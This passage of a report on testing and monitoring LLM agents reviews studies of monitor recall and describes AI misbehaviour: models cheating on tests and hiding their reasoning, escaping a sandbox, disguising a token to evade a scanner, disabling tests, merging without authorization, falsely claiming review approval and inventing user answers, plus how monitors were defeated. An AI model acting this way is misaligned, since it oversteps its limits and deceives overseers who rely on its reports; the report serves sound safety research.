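| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average of all ten | | 44% | 41% | 34% |

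The number of tests is a poor guide to these scores. Aider and PR-Agent each have just over 20,000 lines of code, mostly in Python, and almost the same number of tests (489 and 478), yet Aider's mutation score is twice as high.

The quality of the test environment may explain more. Developers of all ten agents make heavy use of mocks, stand-ins that return prepared answers in place of the real model or an outside service. Xiong and colleagues note similar findings in *Tangent* (Pan, Stennett and colleagues, 2026), a study of tests in agent applications. Mocks make tests cheap and repeatable, but their answers must resemble what the rest of the harness expects. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers that produce valid model responses, scripted interactions and simulated servers, so they can easily test many situations. OpenClaw's developers also have many mocks but organised them less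 systematically, so each new situation takes more work to set up. This explanation comes from reading the two sets of tests, and nobody has tested it by experiment.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) presents a method that combines mocked model responses, recordings of each run and automatic checks of what happened. Its case studies suggest that the method helps developers find the causes of failures faster, but the evaluation is qualitative and does not compare development with and without the method on a large scale. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined tests that developers had written. According to Xiong and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind mainly describe patterns, such as whether a test checks one function or the whole system. These patterns help show where effort goes,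 but they do not measure how many faults the tests would detect.

Some parts of the harness have better tests than others. Xiong and colleagues took a random sample of 700 decision points in the code that depends on model output. The tests produced every possible outcome at 26% of them, some outcomes at 25% and none at 50%. Policy guards, which allow or refuse an action, had the best coverage, with every outcome tested for half of those in the sample (15 of 30). The share was 38% for decisions about tool calls, 18% for recovery from errors and 14% for orchestration, the code that decides which step or agent comes next.

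Xiong and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how hard the tests are to write. A tool call has a fixed format, and a developer can set a mocked policy to return yes or no. Orchestration and error recovery depend on what happened earlier in the run, so a test has to recreate that history.

Policy guards get the most thorough tests, which is encouraging for teams that rely on runtime controls, although half of the guards in this small sample still had at least one untested outcome. What happens after a guard blocks an action may depend on the error-recovery code. In the refund agent, that code might ask an employee for help, retry the payment or wrongly record the refund as complete. A guard could therefore be right to block a payment, and the agent could still mishandle the customer's request.

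### Bugs that better tests would have caught

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to improve on the developers' tests by writing new ones. It finds output-dependent code that the existing tests don't run and prompts the model to write a test that reaches it. The prompt instructs the model to follow the data formats and sequences of events that the rest of the harness relies on, and the model can look up the relevant definitions in the code. With two hours per project and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, HarnessTester raised line coverage of output-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.

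The researchers then checked whether such tests catch real bugs. They collected 250 bugs that the agents' developers had already fixed, and kept only those that no existing test could expose. They gave HarnessTester the location of the faulty code, but not the fix or a description of the bug. A bug counted as detected if a generated test failed on the old version and passed on the fixed one, and a manual review confirmed that the test had exposed that bug.

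HarnessTester detected 43 of the 250 bugs. The best general-purpose test generators detected 2, and a version of HarnessTester without the support for formats and sequences detected 15. Seven more of HarnessTester's tests met the automatic criterion but were false positives. One left out a required field and expected the program to handle the omission in a way its developers had never promised.

Developers eventually understood and fixed all 207 missed bugs, so someone who knew the correct behaviour could probably have written tests for most of them. But a test generator works mainly from the code, which may not show what the developers intended. For the refund agent's date conversion, a generator might write a test that expects 5 March to become 3 May, because that is what the code does. HarnessTester may also have missed some bugs because it used a small model.

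The 17% figure is also not a general estimate of what better testing can catch. It excludes every bug that the developers' own tests could expose, which makes testing look less useful than it is. However, HarnessTester had the location of each bug, which developers don't have when they look for unknown bugs.

These results mean that generated tests would help a team that relies on monitoring, but would leave most such bugs in place. Suppose a release contains 100 equally harmful bugs of this kind, and a monitor prevents the harm from half of them, leaving 50. If generated tests first removed 17 bugs, the same monitor would leave about 42, provided it did equally well on the bugs the tests missed. The 50% is an assumption, because Xiong and colleagues did not try a monitor on the 207 bugs.

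The researchers also ran HarnessTester on the latest releases of 11 codebases, testing 100 functions in each and inspecting every failing test by hand. They found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those by the time the paper was submitted. The model cost about $82 to run, or 67 cents per bug, not counting the time spent on inspection. Because the model cost so little, a tight budget is a weak reason to skip this testing and rely on a monitor to find such bugs.

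One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The program is supposed to remove passwords and access keys from the history it saves, but it missed any in lists nested inside other lists. Dai and colleagues mention that the project had tests for filtering sensitive values out of the results of actions, but those tests covered a different route from the one that leaked. A reviewer could therefore have correctly recorded that the project had both the control and a test for it, despite the leak. A monitor that read only tool calls would have had little to flag, because the agent's actions could all have been legitimate. Searching the saved files for known keys could have found the leak, but only after a key had been written to disk.

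HarnessTester's results don't show whether more thoroughly tested agents have fewer bugs. It found 5 bugs in Kimi Code, which had the highest mutation score and tied for the fewest bugs. But it found 15 in OpenClaw, which had a mutation score of 53%, and only 7 in GPT Researcher, which had a score of 4%. The comparison is rough because the codebases differ in complexity and HarnessTester may work better on some than on others. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow well-tested and poorly tested agents after release and compare their incidents, which none of these studies does.

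### Faults in the frameworks underneath

Many developers build agents on a framework, a software library that supplies much of the harness. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) classified 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. Each report was assigned to one of five stages in the agent's lifecycle, which are initialization, perception of inputs, "self-action" (reasoning, tool calls and carrying out the task), interaction with other agents, and evolution through feedback and memory updates. Self-action accounted for 92% of the reports.

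The stage records where users observed a problem, not where developers introduced it, so 92% of the faults did not necessarily originate there. The refund agent's date fault, for example, would probably count as self-action because it surfaces as a wrong payment. Self-action also covers most of what an agent does.

The causes of failures are better evidence of whether they originate in development. In a sample of 1,000 reports from four of the frameworks, the most common cause was misconfiguration (18.9%). Other causes included incorrect use of the framework's programming interface (13.6%), changes to that interface that broke existing agents (12.0%), errors in encoding or decoding stored data (10.6%), and errors in parsing the model's output (9.4%). Developers could look for many of these faults before release, for example by giving the parser malformed responses, but tests before release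 can't cover later interface changes.

For *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to summarise 8,710 developer discussions, then matched the problems to stages from design to maintenance. Version conflicts caused over a quarter of the technical obstacles and were most frequent during deployment and maintenance. In about 8% of cases, agents kept calling tools or other agents until they reached a limit on the number of repetitions. Such a limit is a simple runtime control that can end a loop whatever its cause, but it leaves the task unfinished. The percentages are only approximate. The researchers reviewed only 500 of the summaries by hand, and the share of performance problems is 25% in the paper's introduction but 16% in its results.

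The symptoms in the sample of 1,000 bug reports matter for monitoring. Zhu and colleagues found that 76% of the reports described incorrect behaviour, mainly wrong or missing results, and only 5.5% described a crash. In an earlier study of deep-learning frameworks, which developers use to build and train neural networks, crashes made up 51%. The difference is partly because agent frameworks keep running after some errors. The experts who labelled the symptoms agreed only moderately, but the gap between the studies is large. The reports include only problems that somebody noticed, so silent failures may be even more common.

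An alarm that only detects crashes would therefore miss most of these bugs. Catching them requires an independent reference, such as the courier's records for the date fault.

Another 3.8% of the sampled reports concerned the monitoring software itself. Components that log or trace the agent's work failed or interrupted that work, for example because they validated data too strictly or had trouble with a network certificate. Tests of a monitor should therefore also cover what the agent does when the monitoring code fails.

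## Experiments: which failures monitors catch

In experiments, monitors stop nearly all actions that a written rule forbids, but they find far fewer of the runs that end in a plausible wrong result. Few of these experiments measure recall, false positives and delay together. The experiments also use different agents, tasks and failures, so a higher percentage in one does not mean a better monitor. For the same reason, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) does not compare its results directly with related work.

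### Fixed rules on tool calls

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a small language for writing rules that an agent must obey. Each rule names an event that triggers the check, the conditions to test, and the response if they hold. For the refund agent, the rule on large refunds would work like this:

1. The model requests a refund of €400, which triggers the rule.
2. The harness checks whether the amount is above €100 and whether an employee has approved it.
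3. The amount is too high and no approval exists, so the harness holds the payment and asks an employee.

Rules can also cover several steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a rule that every irreversible action on an object must follow an approval for that object. The monitor enforces this by keeping a list of approvals and checking each new action against the list, so an approval for one order doesn't allow a refund on another.

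Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested rules of this kind on simulated agents that control robots. Across 1,000 randomized trials, their framework intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions before they ran. Other methods that checked actions in advance did about equally well, which suggests that the choice among these methods matters little once someone has specified what is forbidden.

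A monitor can detect far more violations than it blocks. Wang and colleagues report that MI9, the framework from Barclays, detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios but blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations. A rival system based on OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, detected 94% and blocked 12%. For a shop that relies on monitoring to prevent wrong payments, the share blocked matters more than the share detected.

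Even these figures should be read with caution, because language models produced all the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and agent runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the logs of what each framework would have recorded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the logs. The experiment therefore measured a model's simulation of the frameworks. Wang and colleagues say that it needs to be complemented by validation in live systems.

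Their false-positive rate of 0.0121% also has an unusual definition: the share of detections that were false, rather than the share of harmless actions the monitor flagged. If they averaged it over scenarios, as they did for their other measures, a single scenario in which one of eight detections was false would produce this value. Real agents would probably produce more varied harmless behaviour than the 362 scenarios without an attack.

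*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports a more informative experiment on simple rules. Its monitor stopped the agent from answering after a second tool or data-format error, or when the answer contained a number found in none of the tool results. The researchers also ran the same tasks without the monitor, so they could check whether the stopped runs would have gone wrong.

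In one comparison, about 56% of the unmonitored answers were wrong. The error rule stopped 139 runs, 85% of which would have given a wrong answer. If the comparison covered all 600 tasks, the rule's recall was about 35% and its false-positive rate about 8%. The number rule stopped 62 runs, but only 24% of these would have given a wrong answer, partly because the rule flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures.

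Together, the two rules lowered the share of tasks with a wrong answer by 23 percentage points, but stopping the same number of runs at random would have lowered it by about 19, because so many answers were wrong. In another comparison, the monitor did worse than chance. Of the 186 runs it stopped, 100 would have gone wrong, compared with about 130 if it had chosen runs at random. Counting only the failures a monitor stopped can therefore make a useless monitor look effective, especially if the agent fails often.

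This rule-based monitor took a median of 7 microseconds per run, while the language model took 3.6 seconds. The rules are fast enough to check every action before it runs without a noticeable delay.

### Models that review actions or whole runs

For each proposed refund, the harness might send a second model the customer's email, the policy and the steps so far, and prompt it to estimate how likely the refund is to be wrong. The second model returns a score and a short explanation. If the score exceeds the developers' threshold, the harness holds the payment.

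*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests whether reviewers reading a finished run notice false successes, in which an agent fails at its task but ends as if it had succeeded. It uses tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, to compare model reviewers with a detector that scores the structure of a run instead of asking a model for a verdict.

| Runs flagged | False successes found by the best model reviewer | Found by the structural detector | Expected from random flagging |
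|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 51% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% | 72% | 10% |

The best model reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did little better than random flagging. At the 10% level, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 8% to 17%, which includes the recall expected by chance. The structural detector did much better, although half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes and that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest.

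*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* concludes that neither method is precise enough, and that large gains would probably require checking the agent's record directly against its environment. In the shop, this would mean comparing the agent's statement "I have refunded €40" with the payment provider's account. This check doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's message is, but it needs access to the account.

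A reviewer that knows a run has failed may still not know where it went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best for finding the decisive step was right in only 14.2%. In *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues gave models 148 recorded runs containing 841 errors that people had labelled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11%.

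Both tests used models that are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better. The difficulty matters because the shop's response depends on which step failed. If the harness misread a date, the shop should correct the date before retrying. If the payment ran twice, the shop should recover one of the payments.

Anthropic also uses this kind of review on live traffic. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, its model Claude assesses each conversation immediately after a response. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

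The 78% is recall relative to the classifier, so it does not count harm that both missed. For example, if the classifier finds 80% of harmful conversations, self-assessment finds 62% (0.78 × 80%), plus any it finds that the classifier missed. The data come from conversations in which a user may seek harmful help, so they provide little evidence about agents that make mistakes on ordinary tasks. The system flags conversations for later investigation and does not block anything itself.

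### Chain-of-thought monitors

A chain-of-thought monitor reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Suppose the refund agent writes in its reasoning that an order is outside the 30-day window, but that it will enter a later delivery date because the customer is angry. The harness sends this text to the monitor with the proposed tool call. The monitor flags the plan to falsify the date, and the harness holds the call until an employee reviews it. If the monitor read only the tool call, the change might look like an ordinary date correction.

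The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), which studied a model in training that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test program exit early so that it appeared to pass. GPT-4o, a weaker model used as the monitor, caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it could read only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model in training for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

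This result is encouraging for catching deliberate misbehaviour, but many agent failures are honest mistakes. With the faulty date conversion, the agent would write that the parcel arrived on 3 May and that the customer is within the 30-day window, so nothing in its reasoning would suggest a violation.

Chain-of-thought monitoring also depends on what the model writes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI evaluates it during training and before deployment. A developer who skips these tests does not know how well a chain-of-thought monitor will work after release, and its reliability can change with a new version of the model.

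OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, produced written reasoning that was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of Astra's ability to evade oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The model began to detect when it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly. OpenAI also said that Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

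But Tom's Hardware reports that Astra also misbehaved less often on one of OpenAI's internal tests of safety in computer use, where 3.4% of its outcomes were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor stopped 90% of Sol's misaligned outcomes, the rest would still get through in 1.9% of cases. More would get through with Astra only if the monitor stopped fewer than about 45% of its misaligned outcomes. This is only an illustration, because the two tests cover different situations. But it shows that a less monitorable model can still be safer overall, although its remaining failures are harder to find.

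OpenAI uses three layers of monitors in its own research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person.

In September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the record of July's Hugging Face intrusion, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room, a newer OpenAI system, cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop a job.

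A monitor with a 15-minute delay may still stop an attack that takes many hours, but it would be far too late to stop a refund that leaves the account in seconds.

### Detectors of unusual behaviour

Some monitors look for departures from normal behaviour without a description of any particular failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* uses a classical statistical method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The monitor learns from healthy runs how common different kinds of step are, then gives each new step a surprise value xₜ, which is higher for more unusual steps. It adds up the surprise like this:

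Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here k is the amount of surprise allowed at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. For example, let k = 1.5 and h = 4, and suppose an ordinary step has a surprise value of 1. If the refund agent takes two ordinary steps and then repeats an order lookup three times, each with a value of 3, S rises from 0 to 1.5, then 3, then 4.5, and the alarm sounds on the third repetition. If only one step had a value of 3, S would fall back to 0 over the next three ordinary steps.

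The method needs no examples of failures, so it suits a team that doesn't know how its agent will fail. However, someone has to decide which runs are healthy. If the developers never noticed the date fault, they will count runs with wrong delivery dates as healthy, and the monitor will treat those dates as normal. Poor testing can therefore weaken this kind of monitor.

Qin and colleagues tested a framework that checks a simulated robot's actions in advance and monitors them as they run. It stopped 96% of actions that were forbidden from the start and detected 61.3% of violations that arose during execution. Methods that only checked actions in advance detected none of the violations that arose during execution. The share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely after conditions changed fell from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recovery attempts succeeded.

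*Learn then Bet* (2026) trains a monitor to stop runs that are likely to fail. Developers choose an error budget, which sets the balance between stopping good runs and missing bad ones. In a test on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, the monitor had a false-positive rate of 13.64% and cut the amount of text the model processed or generated by 34.46%. The share of delivered answers that were correct rose from 18.33% to 21.59%.

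The percentages also imply that the monitor's recall was about 30%. In 120 runs, they correspond to 22 that would have succeeded, of which the monitor stopped 3, and 98 that would have failed, of which it stopped 29. The monitor could therefore cut the cost of a weak agent by about a third, but nearly four out of five delivered answers would still be wrong.

### When several models make the same mistake

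Adding a second reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same failures as the first, because this positive covariance raises the rate of unstopped failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time.

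Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the reviewer from a different provider than the agent may therefore give less independence than the buyer expects. However, the study covered isolated answers, and a reviewer's task is easier if it can consult records that the agent didn't use.

Different methods may complement each other better than different models. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the scores of the structural detector and the model reviewer correlated at 0.41, and each found some false successes that the other missed. Combining them improved the ranking of runs by risk, even though the reviewer alone had performed poorly.

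### Checks that never run

Recall may be lower on a busy server than when measured on one run at a time. The team behind SGLang, software for running language models, measured how many safety checks finished under heavy traffic. With 64 simultaneous users and standard memory clean-up, the server dropped 18.38% of the checks, according to AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026). When the team protected the memory that the checks needed, the server generated about 60 million tokens (pieces of text) over six hours without missing a check.

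Dropped checks reduce recall. If a monitor catches 90% of failures when it runs, but 18.38% of its checks never happen, it catches about 73% overall. The loss could be greater if failures are more common at busy times, such as during a sale when the shop receives many unusual requests.

If developers let the harness treat a missing monitor result as permission, the agent continues unmonitored. Stopping the agent instead makes customers wait, but no unchecked action goes through. Raj reports that OpenAI chose the stricter design for Control Room, which denies all requests if the service becomes unavailable. Developers can test the stricter design before release by overloading the monitor and checking that the agent stops.

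### Which failures monitors catch well and poorly

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) assessed how well their own monitoring framework, RiskGate, covers eleven failures of AI agents. Shapira and colleagues had documented the failures during two weeks of deliberate attacks on agents in a live laboratory. Marín and Chaudhary rated coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one.

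The two high ratings were for resource exhaustion and denial of service, where unstable behaviour should trigger an automatic stop. The low rating was for harmful collaboration between agents, because the framework monitors each agent separately. The eight partial ratings included disclosure of sensitive information, identity spoofing and a defamatory message sent to many people. For identity spoofing, the framework would mainly detect changes in behaviour after the attacker had gained access. For the defamatory message, it would help only if it controlled the messaging tool.

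The two authors based these ratings on analysis of their own design. They did not run the framework on the eleven failures, and they leave empirical evaluation to future work. The ratings still match the experiments in one respect, because in both a monitor does best when the failure has an obvious outward sign.

| Kind of failure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An explicitly forbidden action | 96% intercepted | Simulated robots |
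| Repeated tool errors | 85% of stopped runs would have gone wrong | Comparison with unmonitored runs |
| Loops and runaway resource use | High coverage | Authors' analysis only |
| A plausible but wrong result | 13% found by the best model reviewer, 72% by a structural detector | Simulated customer service, with 10% of runs flagged |
| Harm spread over permitted steps | Missed by checks on single steps | Worked examples only |
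| Harm spread over several agents | Low coverage | Authors' analysis only |

None of the experiments measures recall on loops separately. But a simple limit on steps or spending will eventually stop any loop it covers, so the main uncertainty is how much the loop costs before then. One agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues was stuck in a loop for nine days.

Marín and Chaudhary illustrate harm spread over permitted steps with an agent that attempts five bank transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each below the $5,000 limit above which a second approval is needed. A detector compares the agent's recent tool use with its past behaviour. After four transfers, it measures a change of 0.002 bits, far below the alarm threshold of 0.085. A rule against splitting payments then blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has left the account. As stated, the rule covers three or more transfers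 that are each below the limit but together exceed it, so it should already have applied to the third.

In their example of gradual discrimination, the delay is longer. A loan-screening agent at first refuses 12% of applicants in every group, but its refusal rate for a minority group rises steadily to 38% over 500 applications. The bias alert triggers only when the gap exceeds 25 percentage points, which happens at about the 480th application. By then, the agent would have refused about seven more minority applicants than at the original rate. The framework also tracks the trend so that it can act sooner, but it would then be acting on less evidence, because the difference is not yet statistically significant at the 300th application.

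Unstated requirements are missing from the table because experiments can hardly test them. To score a monitor, researchers need to know which runs were wrong, and they can't know that unless someone has stated the requirement. If both the shop and the researchers overlook bank reversals, they count a double payment as a correct refund and score the monitor as right for letting it through.

### Why planted failures may overstate recall

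The highest detection rates, 99.81% for MI9 and 96.2% for simulated robots, come from tests with artificial violations. The two experiments with ordinary agent mistakes imply recall of roughly 30% to 35%. There are several reasons to expect planted violations to inflate recall, but this gap doesn't show by how much, because the experiments also involved different kinds of failure.

Wang and colleagues, for example, tested MI9 on planted failures that suit it. They had a model write runs containing particular violations, such as skipping an approval, and used the same rubric to define the violations and to score every framework. A monitor built around approvals and permissions is likely to do well on such runs.

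Planted failures can also be more sudden than real ones. A researcher can insert a forbidden command at one step, whereas a real mistake may start with a misread date and only become harmful ten steps later. If the test replays recorded runs, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* does, the agent cannot react to the monitor. Replaying the same runs makes it easier to compare rules, but it doesn't show whether a blocked agent would ask for help or try another way to take the same action. Agents that try to avoid detection can lower recall further.

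In MI9's test, 671 of the 1,033 scenarios contained an attack. Attacks are much rarer in most real systems, so a far larger share of alerts would be false there, even with the same recall and false-positive rate.

A team can get a more realistic estimate by letting the agent make its own mistakes on test tasks and checking which ones the monitor flags, as the comparison with unmonitored runs did. The team has to find the mistakes without relying on the monitor, for instance by comparing every refund in the sample with bank and courier records.

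## Observation: what developers have found by watching agents in use

Records of real use avoid one weakness of the experiments, because no researcher planted the mistakes that the agents make. But nobody marks the failed runs in advance, so developers can count only the failures they notice. Much of the published evidence is about coding agents, including those that AI companies use for their own work.

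### A model that OpenAI paused and then restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, revised the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

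In one incident, a model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request, a public proposal to change the project's code on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked their access to the outside, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then published the pull request.

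OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

In another incident, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them from the server that scored the answers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the code ran, so the scanner had no complete token to detect. The model openly explained this plan in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a chain-of-thought monitor could probably have caught it.

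OpenAI blames the gap in its tests mainly on their short length. Evaluations built for short tasks give a persistent model little opportunity to keep trying after it meets an obstacle. Long tests, however, take a lot of computing time. If each run lasts a day, the 300 clean runs needed to bound the failure rate at 1% take 300 days of computing, although developers can run many in parallel.

Yet the speedrun incident happened during an internal evaluation of how well the model could train another model. The record of that capability test also showed a safety failure, so longer safety tests, or a closer look at long capability tests, might have revealed the behaviour before staff used the model for other work. OpenAI says limited, monitored use exposed the problems, but does not say whether an automatic alert, an employee or someone outside the company first noticed each incident.

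Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, and to remember its instructions during long runs.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session. The user then decides whether the model may continue.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the monitor had done.

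OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It gives no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate the monitor's recall. The replay also used known failures, which had helped to shape the new safeguards, so it is weaker evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

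The label "low severity" may also depend partly on luck. In one missed case, the model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. In another, it logged into other machines under its user's account without a good reason, and tried but failed to get into machines belonging to other employees.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. But it had changed the model, the tests, the monitor and the user's controls at the same time, so this result can't show how much the monitor contributed. OpenAI also found that improving the model on evaluations built from incidents made it behave more safely in use, which suggests that some of the benefit came from better testing.

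The monitor also interrupted legitimate work. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary pauses, but has not published the monitor's false-positive rate. The rate matters because a user who has dismissed many false alarms may let the agent continue after the next pause without reading the trajectory.

### What Google DeepMind's monitors flag

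*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that a prototype monitor at Google DeepMind has analysed a million coding-agent tasks. It reads the trajectories after the fact, sorts suspicious events by type of threat and passes them to people for review.

In the flagged events, the agent had often misunderstood the request or been too eager to complete it, and most events did not involve an agent working against its user. A refund agent, for example, might pay a customer before checking the delivery date because the email sounded urgent. More testing with ambiguous requests might catch some of these mistakes before release.

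But the kind of event that makes up most of the flags does not necessarily make up most of the failures. An agent that hides its intentions is less likely to trigger a flag, and an honest mistake such as the date fault may look normal. Shah and Flynn do not give the number of flagged events or the share that people confirmed.

The review is part of DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap, which treats the company's own agents as possible insider threats. Other AI systems supervise each agent's reasoning and actions. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), the plan contains about 15 protective measures, including network logs that staff can check immediately or later.

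The roadmap matches the timing of a check to the possible harm. Delayed review is acceptable if an action carries little risk and staff can reverse it. The supervisor has to block actions such as a major cyberattack before they happen. As agents get better at evading detection, the roadmap calls for monitors that rely less on the agent's written reasoning and more on its behaviour and perhaps the model's internal activity.

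DeepMind has used records of past runs to help build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of Google's agents. Shah and Flynn report that the monitor lets the company respond in real time to problems such as accidental data deletion. DeepMind also widens an agent's permissions gradually, based on verified behaviour, so observing the agent in use partly tests whether it is ready for the next stage of release.

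The company tracks coverage (the share of traffic it monitors), recall and time to response. Shah and Flynn publish no values for these measures, so the million reviewed tasks show what kinds of problem the monitor flags but not how many it misses.

### METR's 44 incidents

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information.

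METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

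METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. They became known in different ways.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | METR reviewed cheating by the agents and chose the most interesting cases |
| Anthropic's system cards (documents about its models) | 21 | Anthropic published them |
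| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI published them |
| Companies taking part in the assessment | 2 | They shared the cases anonymously |

Nearly half of the incidents on the list came from Anthropic's documents, possibly only because Anthropic published more detail. The counts therefore don't show which company's agents misbehave most. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because METR selected the 18 cases from its own tests, in which it found more than 100 cheating solutions, and doesn't know how many runs the other cases were drawn from.

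In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

This conclusion is encouraging because it means that even serious incidents left visible traces. However, the list could include only incidents that somebody had already found, so it was bound to favour failures that leave traces. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. The claim that monitoring "could have caught" an incident also holds only if somebody runs the monitor, it detects the trace, and a person responds.

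METR also tested some of these assumptions directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

The researcher had an advantage over an agent because the monitors could not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR judges that monitors with access to these would have caught the attempt almost immediately. It found that the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, and concluded that current models would find it very difficult to defeat the monitors. If a later model can plan the same attack without writing the plan where a monitor can read it, the researcher's success becomes a better guide to what that model could do.

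### Coding sessions outside the laboratories

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, looks for failures in 8,600 real sessions of ordinary coding work. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat, and the rest came from the group's own use of coding agents. Transluce used one model, Claude Opus 5, to check each session against written criteria for two kinds of behaviour. It then used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to argue against each severe finding and decide whether to reject it.

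| Severe behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening checks or review without permission | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overstating how complete or well-tested the work was | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Others wrote in their reasoning that they should not disable tests, and then disabled them.

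The difference between the two sets of sessions is large, but its cause is unclear because the users, tasks and models differed. A company therefore can't assume that either rate applies to its own agents. The true rates could also be higher, since Transluce designed its criteria especially to avoid false positives in severe cases and may have missed more cases as a result.

One session shows how faults in the harness and the model can combine. An agent was supposed to interview a user about a software project and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer for each, wrote them into a file of the user's decisions and saved it to the project. The user noticed only because the summary contained choices that nobody had asked about.

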